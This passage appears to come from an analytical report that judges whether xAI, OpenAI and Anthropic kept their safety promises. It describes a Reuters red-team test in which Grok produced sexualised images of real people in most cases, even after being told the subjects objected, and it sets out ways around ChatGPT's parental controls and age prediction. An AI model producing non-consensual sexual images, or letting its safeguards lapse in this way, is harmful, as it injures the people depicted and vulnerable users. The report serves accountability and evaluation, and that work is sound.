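The center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Musk wrote on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. Both could be true, because the center's definition also covers people in underwear, swimwear or sexual positions.

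### What X restricted

At first xAI did not change Grok. Musk warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Conger and colleagues date the first restriction to 8 January, when X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Futurism dates it to 9 January and notes that subscribers could still undress people in images. Horvath, reporting for NBC News, found that the account also seemed to have stopped making sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), but that Grok's app, its website and the Grok tab inside X would still remove clothing.

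X went further on 14 January. It said that new technical safeguards stopped the Grok account from altering pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses*. This applied to everyone, including subscribers. X also confirmed the paid-only limit and announced a geoblock, which DW reported would stop all users generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

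| Way of using Grok | Paid-only limit | Ban on editing real people into revealing clothing | Geoblock on generating such images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public @grok account on X | Yes | Yes, for all users | Where illegal |
| Grok tab inside X | No | No | Where illegal |
| Grok's app and website | No | No | No |

Conger and colleagues reported the following week that the restrictions did not extend to the app or website (last row of the table).

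### The gaps in the wording

X's announcement banned the edits only on the Grok account that replies in public, although most people think of Grok as one product. The ban limited how far the images spread, which matters a great deal to the victims, but it did much less to stop someone from making an image privately and sending it to the victim's classmates or colleagues.

"Revealing clothing such as bikinis" leaves out much of what people had complained about. In January Grok had also put women in sexual poses and covered them in fluids, and a picture can be degrading even if the person is fully dressed. The phrase also leaves unclear whether a leotard or a towel counts as revealing.

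The geoblock's scope is even harder to determine, because X didn't list the countries it covered and left itself to decide what each country's law prohibits. A geoblock also depends on where the user is, so it may not protect a woman in a country that bans such images if the person altering her photograph is in one that doesn't.

X said it had "implemented technological measures", a claim it could say was true even if the measures sometimes failed. But X also said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. A reader of both statements could reasonably expect Grok to stop making these images everywhere, although the restrictions X promised were narrower.

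### The Reuters test

On the evening of the announcement, reporters whose findings appear on techyes used a free account in the Grok app to make revealing images of a person in a bikini. Free users could do this because neither the paid-only limit nor the editing ban covered the app.

Reuters ran a much larger test and published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, but not for full nudity or explicit sex acts. The reporters had agreed to take part, but they told Grok made-up stories in which the person in the picture had not consented.

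The full story, in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives results for two rounds. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, or 82 percent. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In one exchange, Grok kept producing images after a reporter said the man in the photograph had seen them and was crying.

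On 27 and 28 January, Grok met 29 of 43 requests, or 67 percent. This was a lower rate than in the first round, but a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The company didn't answer when Reuters asked whether it had altered Grok between the two rounds.

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Grok called a request inappropriate in only seven cases. In some other cases it returned a generic error message or a picture of someone else, so these may not have been refusals. xAI repeatedly replied to Reuters with the words "Legacy Media Lies".

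These results show that Grok still sexualised people even when told that they objected. Reuters found that the failures came from the Grok chatbot and that the public account was no longer producing such images on the same scale, so the results don't establish that X had broken its ban on edits by that account.

The test also doesn't show whether the geoblock worked, even though some of the reporters were in Britain. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already illegal there, but creating one became illegal only on 6 February, according to Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator. X could therefore argue that in January its own wording didn't require it to block images that a British user made in private.

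### Later tests

Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January Grok's public account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) called the safeguards "flimsy" but accepted that they stopped some of the more obvious requests.

In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported dozens of sexualised images and videos of real people that had appeared on X over the previous month. They showed women, many of them pop stars or actors, in towels, sports bras and skintight costumes. None was naked or appeared to be a minor. The number of such posts seemed to have fallen significantly since January, and Grok turned down or ignored many of the public requests that reporters saw.

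NBC News searched for failures instead of sending Grok a fixed set of requests, so we can't tell what share of attempts produced the dozens of images it found. Users posted some of the images themselves and could have made them in the app. But Grok's own account posted others, and putting a real woman in a towel or sports bra is hard to reconcile with a ban on revealing clothing.

Most of the images disappeared from X after NBC News shared its findings with xAI. X then said it strictly prohibited users from undressing real people and had extensive safeguards, including continuous monitoring and frequent model updates. But removing examples supplied by a journalist is easy and doesn't show that the underlying weakness is gone.

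A *WIRED* investigation in June reached similar conclusions. IBTimes UK covered it in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that the investigation had found dozens of images and videos from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. Some were stylised but others looked like photographs, and the women depicted included at least one politician.

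The latest test is more encouraging but much smaller. In October the *Guardian* asked several chatbots to alter a picture of a woman, and both Grok and ChatGPT declined to remove her dress, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). Grok then offered a "less explicit version" that might show her in underwear. The woman was AI-generated, so the test is only indirect evidence of how Grok treats photographs of real people.

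### Why outsiders could check so quickly

Outsiders could test X's promise because it concerned Grok's output, which anyone with an account can see. A reporter needed only a colleague's photograph and permission to use it. Failures were easy to recognise and frequent enough to measure. Grok produced 45 images in Reuters' first round of requests. If it had blocked nine in ten of those requests, the reporters would have expected five or six.

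xAI's earlier promise to review every change to Grok's prompt offered no such test, because a reviewed change and an unreviewed one can produce identical answers.

Outsiders can't fully test even this promise. Reuters could show that Grok met fewer requests in late January, but not whether xAI had changed anything. Nobody outside the company can count the images people make privately in the app, and researchers can't lawfully test whether Grok will make sexual images of children. The paid-only limit may have discouraged abuse, but it also made independent checking harder. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks sexual images of children, told NBC News that its analysts had been unable to search behind Grok's paywall.

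### What regulators and courts have established

Regulators can demand the internal records that reporters lack, but they have been slow to publish conclusions. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. X's editing ban didn't cover the standalone Grok app either.

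Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom also planned its own tests of X and of Grok on X for February and March. These could be the best evidence on the public account, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, gives no results from them. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the case to focus on illegal content and had not decided whether X had broken the law. It can fine X up to 10 percent of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue.

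The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January, and it was still pending on 3 December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. The Commission's last case against X took two years. It ended in a €120 million fine for breaching transparency rules, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

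An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week Vergnolle wrote. X promised to block these images wherever they are illegal, so it may now have to extend its geoblock across the EU if it hasn't already. How much X must block depends on whether the ban covers images of people in bikinis and underwear or only nudity.

Canada's privacy commissioner has come closest to judging whether the January restrictions worked. In preliminary findings that InternetUA summarised in June, the commissioner said that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in safeguards from the start. The commissioner had so far seen no evidence that the new limits were effective, but did not go as far as finding that they had failed.

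A Dutch court went further in March and ordered xAI to stop Grok from generating undressing images of adults or children. xAI had argued at the hearing that it could not prevent all abuse and should not be punished for what malicious users did. That argument is reasonable for occasional failures, but it doesn't explain why Grok complied with most of Reuters' requests when its rivals complied with none.

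US states have made serious allegations that no court has yet tested. California announced an investigation on the day of X's statement, PBS reported, and told NBC News in April that it was still under way. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. Virginia calls X's January statements about the editing restrictions "false, deceptive or misleading", because users could still make the images through the app and website. X can answer that those statements named only the Grok account. Virginia's case may depend on whether ordinary readers would have noticed that limit.

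New Mexico sued on 1 December and named Musk personally. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the state alleges that when users publicly ask Grok on X to undress someone, it replies with what looks like a real nude photograph of that person, no matter how young they are. If the state can show that Grok did this after 14 January, it would have much stronger evidence that the editing ban failed than anything NBC News found.

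In a statement quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) blamed "bad actors" for the misuse of Grok's image tool and said it had quickly strengthened its safeguards in response. The company added that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok.

### Verdicts

**X kept its promise to limit image creation through the public Grok account to paying users, based on evidence up to April 2026.** No report describes a free user making images through that account after the limit took effect. Reporters used a free account on 14 January, but they used it in the Grok app, not through the public Grok account.

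**As of April 2026, X had only partly kept its promise to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.** The account ignored or refused many requests that it would have fulfilled in early January, but it still posted some images of the kind X said it had prevented. This verdict could change if Ofcom's test results show what share of requests succeeded.

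**As of December 2026, outsiders cannot tell whether X kept its promise to block such images where they are illegal.** X has not published a list of the countries where it blocks them, and no published test compares the results of the same request in a country that bans these images and one that doesn't.

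## OpenAI's promises of parental controls and safer long conversations

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and blamed ChatGPT for his death. That day OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and over the next five weeks it promised several changes for teenagers and people in distress. It released parental controls within a month, as promised, and added age prediction and a trusted-contact feature in 2026. It never set a deadline for making long conversations safer, and most of the evidence that it has done so comes from its own tests.

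### What OpenAI promised and when it delivered

The Raines' claims include wrongful death and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) doesn't name their son, but it mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who used ChatGPT during acute crises. The company said its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer the safeguards should have prevented.

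| Promise | OpenAI's wording and deadline | What OpenAI delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | "Soon" on 26 August 2025, then "within the next month" on 2 September | Released on 29 September 2025 |
| Routing of distressed users to reasoning models | "Soon" on 2 September 2025 | In testing by late September 2025 |
| Age prediction | "Building toward" it on 16 September 2025, then "over the coming months" on 29 September | Rollout began on 20 January 2026 |
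| Contact with a trusted person | "Exploring" it on 26 August 2025, then "soon" on 27 February 2026 | Rollout began on 7 May 2026, for adults only |
| Stronger safeguards in long conversations | "We're strengthening these mitigations", with no deadline | Test results in October 2025 and May 2026 |

On 2 September OpenAI previewed its plans for the next 120 days, through 31 December. The four areas of work it listed did not include long conversations, so the most serious weakness it had admitted had no schedule. OpenAI may have left long conversations out because it had said it was already fixing that problem.

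OpenAI released the parental controls 27 days after it set the deadline. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how a parent can link to a teenager's account, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off voice, memory or image generation. Linking also filters some content and turns on alerts about possible self-harm. OpenAI had said parents would be able to disable "memory and chat history", but its announcement lists no separate switch for chat history, though the memory setting may cover it.

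Age prediction took about four months. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active, and the age the user gave. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie.

Trusted Contact lets an adult nominate another adult for OpenAI to notify in a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says trained staff review each case before sending a notification, aim to do so within an hour, and don't share the conversation. OpenAI had been exploring an emergency contact for teenagers, chosen with parental oversight, but Trusted Contact excludes teenagers. Their linked parent gets the alerts instead, which is little help to a teenager whose distress is about that parent.

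OpenAI chose to route distressed users' messages to reasoning models because these models follow safety guidelines more consistently, but by early October it was sending many of those messages to GPT-5 Instant instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says only that these messages go to "safer models".

### Whether parents receive the alerts

Outsiders can test the alerts by linking two accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, did in 2026. It tested ChatGPT in July and early August, then repeated the tests after 18 August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users the company knows or believes to be under 18. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for children.

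Testers posing as teenagers talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. None of these conversations triggered an alert, although some lasted up to an hour. Fowler (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the institute received four alerts in all, each on an account with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

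Random misses are an unlikely explanation. Even if alerts worked only one time in five, the chance of receiving none on 12 accounts would be 7 percent. Something about the new accounts probably stopped the alerts. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported that OpenAI said most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. According to Fowler, OpenAI disclosed after the tests that its systems can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account, but the institute also saw failures long after that.

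The times of each link and each conversation would help settle this dispute. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts because a child is in crisis may have no working alerts for hours, and OpenAI didn't mention a delay when it launched the controls. Suicide-prevention experts had warned in an open letter that the most dangerous crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours, according to *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*. An alert that depends on weeks of earlier conversations could miss such a crisis.

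When the institute's clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 percent of responses before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and 23 percent afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent, though ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. The new teen protections may not have caused these declines, because OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT that August.

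Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. This conflict of interest would more likely make its evaluations lenient than harsh.

### How easily a teenager can avoid the controls

A teenager can get around the parental controls without any technical skill. OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says that a teenager can unlink their account from the parent's at any time, although the parent is notified. Consumer Reports pointed out that a teenager can avoid triggering this notification by opening a second account with another email address or by using ChatGPT without logging in.

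Soon after OpenAI released the controls, the Family Online Safety Institute tested them with a simulated teenager's account. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, Zhu reported gaps in age checks, slow enforcement and exposure to risky content. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quoted the testers' conclusion that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent".

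Age prediction should help with the second account, because it doesn't require a parent to do anything. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI promised to "default to the under-18 experience" if it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested this with accounts registered to adults. Over a week, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts that hinted that they were young, by mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in a response, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version.

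OpenAI has a partial defence, since the testers were pretending to be teenagers and may not have used ChatGPT at the times or in the ways that real teenagers do. Adults also sometimes write in a child's voice, for example when drafting a story. But a user who registers as an adult and then repeatedly claims to be 13 gives OpenAI good reason to doubt their age, and OpenAI had promised to treat users as under 18 when in doubt.

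The model has also misclassified real minors as adults, about 12 percent of the time according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. At that rate, 120,000 of every million teenagers assessed would get the adult version. OpenAI could catch more of them by requiring stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but it would then have to ask more adults for a selfie.

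### OpenAI's figures on distress and long conversations

These safeguards affect many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so that share would be about 1.35 million people a week.

OpenAI published its October figures after updating ChatGPT's default model. It estimated that, in real use, responses about self-harm and suicide fell short of its standards 65 percent less often than before. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about these subjects, the updated model met the standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found 52 percent fewer undesirable responses. Their judgement is more independent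 than an automated score, but it is not precise, because clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time across OpenAI's mental-health tests.

For long conversations, OpenAI built a separate test from realistic scenarios that were especially likely to go wrong. It reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". This is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on whether OpenAI counted individual responses or whole conversations. If 95 percent of individual responses are safe, and each is independent of the others, a person in crisis who makes 20 risky requests in one conversation has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one unsafe response. If 95 percent of whole conversations contained no unsafe response, the result is far better.

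OpenAI's next major update on the problem came in May 2026, when *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced "safety summaries", short notes about warning signs in earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use for a limited time. The notes help the model connect, for example, a mention of suicidal thoughts one day with a seemingly harmless question the next. In tests across several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39 percent with GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI's updates improved them by 50 percent in long single conversations.

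OpenAI didn't say what level the 50 percent improvement started from. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it can't have started above 67 percent, or the new figure would exceed 100 percent. At least a third of responses would then have fallen short on this test, seven months after OpenAI reported 95 percent reliability on another. The May test may have been much harder. OpenAI may also have meant that unsafe responses fell by half, in which case the starting point could have been anything.

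Improvements can also reverse when OpenAI changes models, as GPT-5.6 Sol's worse results in simulated conversations about self-harm showed.

Outside research supports OpenAI's original admission. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) finds that a model's safety in its first response doesn't reliably predict its behaviour later, and notes that tests of longer exchanges commonly cover only three to ten turns. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) lists the loss of safety over long conversations as a problem that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged. After OpenAI introduced parental controls, Common Sense Media warned that AI becomes "less safe during extended conversations" and advised teenagers not to use ChatGPT for mental health support.

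Outsiders can run much longer tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured 16 behaviours linked to delusions in GPT-5.4, with up to 400 earlier messages as context. But such tests may not include the routing and safety summaries that ChatGPT adds, so the results may not match what users experience. To check OpenAI's promise fairly, testers would need to run the same long conversations in ChatGPT itself after each new model, and publish the share of safe responses early and late in the exchange.

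OpenAI also holds basic facts that outsiders lack about the features they can see. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky (2026) asked how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) had mentioned "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no number.

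### Objections from families and clinicians

Some clinicians welcomed OpenAI's admission but did not trust the company to act on it. *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) called the admission "surprising and encouraging news", but was sceptical because of what it described as OpenAI's history of putting profit before safety.

Another objection is that parental controls make families responsible for a danger that OpenAI created. A critic told Consumer Reports that the controls leave parents to find and change the settings themselves. Torney and Radesky added that most families don't understand or adopt such controls on social media. OpenAI's best answer is age prediction, which is meant to protect teenagers even if their parents do nothing. But the system didn't recognise the testers who said they were 13, which makes that answer less convincing.

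Families continue to sue. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had grouped the Raine case with 12 others. Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represents the Raines, announced three more lawsuits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These new cases don't by themselves show that the harm recurred after OpenAI changed ChatGPT, because a lawsuit's filing date doesn't show when the harm happened.

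OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement because, it says, the cases are complex and initial filings often leave out important facts. The lawsuits could eventually reveal more than the company's published percentages, because the families can seek its internal records. The litigation was still at an early stage in August 2026, when the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

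### Verdicts

**OpenAI kept its promise to release parental controls within a month.** It released them on 29 September 2025, three days before the deadline. The missed alerts are a serious weakness, but OpenAI had promised to notify parents when its system detected acute distress, not to detect every case.

**OpenAI kept its promise to begin routing some distressed users to reasoning models.** It had started by late September 2025, but it soon sent many of their messages to a different kind of model.

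**As of October 2026, OpenAI had only partly kept its promises about age prediction.** It introduced the system within about four months, but accounts stayed in the adult version after their users repeatedly said they were 13. This verdict would improve with evidence that the system reliably moves real teenagers out of the adult version in the same situation.

**OpenAI kept its February 2026 promise to introduce a trusted contact feature for adults.** It released the feature about ten weeks later. OpenAI had promised only to explore the idea for teenagers, and outsiders cannot determine whether it did.

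**As of October 2026, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations.** OpenAI worked on the problem, and the safety summaries fulfil its related promise to research safeguards that work across several conversations. But its published figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails late in a long conversation.

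## Anthropic's promise of more sensitive quality evaluations

Anthropic's postmortems deal with a less dangerous failure, in which Claude's output got worse and users noticed before the company did. After three bugs in August and September 2025, Anthropic promised evaluations sensitive enough to catch such drops. In spring 2026, users again complained for weeks about problems that Anthropic at first couldn't reproduce with its evaluations, though the causes were different. Outsiders can see little of the promised work. An episode in June 2026 is easier to judge, because Anthropic described the hidden limits on a new model in the model's system card.

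### Three overlapping bugs

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own adjustments, but users are supposed to get equally good responses from all of them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that interfered with this in August and early September 2025.

On 5 August Anthropic's software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were meant for a coming version that could take in a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once. The error affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent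 to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the message before.

From 25 August, a faulty setting on the TPU servers occasionally made Claude produce characters that didn't belong in its response. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September.

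The last bug involved the compiler, the software that turns code into instructions for the chips. To write a response, Claude gives every possible next token a probability and picks at random from the most likely ones. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the most likely token was sometimes dropped, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they thought they had found the cause, a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision, so they fixed that and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a worse fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly sometimes returned completely wrong results. If a user asked for the capital of France, for example, "Paris" might have been missing from the tokens Claude could choose.

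The compiler bug was hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. The company then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and tried changes on a small group of users. None of this caught the bugs. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025), partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a line of code, Claude may spot the error and repair it, and the evaluation records a success even though a user would have to wait for the repair.

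Anthropic's privacy rules also made the problems harder to investigate, because they restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. More fundamentally, Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's server change.

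Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that could more reliably tell a working version of Claude from a broken one, and it promised to keep improving them. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, and to build tools for investigating users' complaints faster without sacrificing their privacy. It had already added a test for out-of-place characters to its release process.

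InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quoted one critic of these promises, the Hacker News commenter Mike Hearn, who was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests" and complained that Anthropic was just relying more on evaluations. A unit test checks one small piece of code automatically. Hearn's criticism fits the compiler bug well, because a test could check that the most likely token is always on the list, though it would have to cover the configurations in which the bug appeared. A unit test would have helped much less with the misrouting, which depended on how live traffic moved between servers.

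### How many tasks it takes to notice a fall

How small a drop an evaluation can detect depends mainly on the number of tasks in it. Suppose Claude normally completes 80 percent of a set of tasks, and testers want an 80 percent chance of noticing a given fall while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If they give separate tasks to the old and new versions, the number of tasks each version needs is about

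n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two versions. Because of the square, a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks to detect.

The table applies this formula to a general fall of three points and to a bug like the misrouting. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't give the effect of misrouting on Claude's success rate, so the halved rate used here for affected requests is an assumption.

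| Situation | Success rates compared | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| A general fall of three points | 80% and 77% | About 2,900 |
| Success halves in 0.8 percent of requests | 80% and 79.68% | About 247,000 |
| Success halves in 16 percent of requests | 80% and 73.6% | About 680 |
| Testers send tasks only to the faulty servers | 80% and 40% | About 20 |

On these assumptions, tracking an average score would have had almost no chance of detecting the misrouting in its first three weeks. A fairly small evaluation could have detected it at its peak, but only if the test requests were routed the same way as users' requests. Continuous evaluation on production systems was therefore the most important promise for this bug.

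Testers can also use fewer tasks if they give the same ones to both versions. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail give no evidence of a difference, so testers can focus on the rest. If the new version fails 4 percent of tasks that the old one passes, and passes 1 percent that the old one fails, the overall fall is still three points, but about 430 tasks are enough to detect it. Testers need more tasks if the model's answers vary a lot between attempts. If the new version fails 9 percent that the old one passes, and passes 6 percent that the old one fails, they need about 1,300.

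Targeted sampling saves far more, as the last row of the table shows, but it is hard to know where to look. Anthropic could have routinely compared its groups of servers with one another, even without suspecting a particular group.

Software can find corrupted output by searching responses for characters that don't belong, so testers don't need to measure success. If one English response in 10,000 contained stray Thai, a search of 30,000 responses would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Anthropic added such a check, which is probably more useful against that bug than a large increase in general benchmarks.

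### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

The next wave of complaints concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). On 23 April, the company published a postmortem that traced the problem to three changes.

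On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. More effort generally gives better results, but some users had found that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was only slightly less intelligent at medium effort and much faster on most tasks. The company explained the change in a message inside Claude Code and later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium and many complained. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

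The memory-clearing bug appeared on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard Claude's older reasoning once, to make the session quicker and cheaper to resume. Instead, it kept discarding reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had chosen to do what it was doing, and users also seem to have reached their usage limits faster. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

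On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in most final responses. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran broader evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

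A drop on one evaluation out of many can easily happen by chance. If engineers run 20 evaluations and nothing has changed, the probability that at least one shows a significant drop is about 40 percent. Anthropic doesn't say how many it ran, but the same drop appeared on two models, which makes chance less likely. Removing the line was sensible either way, because the instruction was easy to do without.

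The evidence from users varied in quality. The most careful came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool uses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reported her finding that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Her findings fit the faults that Anthropic later described, although the postmortem doesn't confirm every finding. Veracode, a security company, found vulnerabilities in 52 percent of coding tasks with Opus 4.7, compared with 51 percent for the much older Opus 4.1. Its figures are less informative because they describe Claude's code in general and don't show a decline that spring.

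### Whether the failure came back

Anthropic promised better evaluations in September 2025, but by the following March its users were again the first to notice a problem. In explaining both problems, the company wrote that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and it credited detailed user reports with helping it find the faults.

Nor did it fix the later faults noticeably faster.

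| Fault | Introduced | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Compiler fault | 25 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 10 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Repeated memory clearing | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

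One argument against calling this a recurrence is that the faults were in different software. In 2025 the faults were in how the models were served, and the promised evaluations were meant to protect quality on all the platforms where Anthropic provides Claude. In 2026 the models and the API worked normally, and Willison blamed the Claude Code harness. One of the 2026 changes also wasn't an undetected fault, since Anthropic chose medium effort knowing it was slightly less capable.

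The weakness in detection recurred in 2026, though with different bugs. These events are poor evidence that Anthropic broke its 2025 promises, because an evaluation that sent requests straight to the API would have produced normal scores throughout March and April, however sensitive it was. To catch the memory-clearing bug, a tester would have had to resume idle sessions in the public version of Claude Code. Anthropic called this a corner case, but Willison estimated that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones, so an evaluation based on how people use the product would have included them.

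The April account contains a hint that the 2025 work helped. Anthropic wrote that it was "able to immediately confirm" that its API and the systems running its models were unaffected. In 2025, Anthropic took weeks to establish that those systems were at fault. Continuous evaluation on production systems would explain the improvement, but Anthropic doesn't say how it made the check, and ordinary server logs might have been enough.

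### The new promises

The April postmortem contains more promises than the one from 2025, and most of them are about Claude Code.

| Promise | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt | Published scores or internal records |
| Add soak periods (time to watch a change before wider release), a broader set of evaluations and gradual rollouts for changes that might lower quality | Records showing when each group of users got a change |
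| Have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code | Staff accounts |
| Improve the company's Code Review tool and release the improved version to customers | Release notes or a customer's own test |
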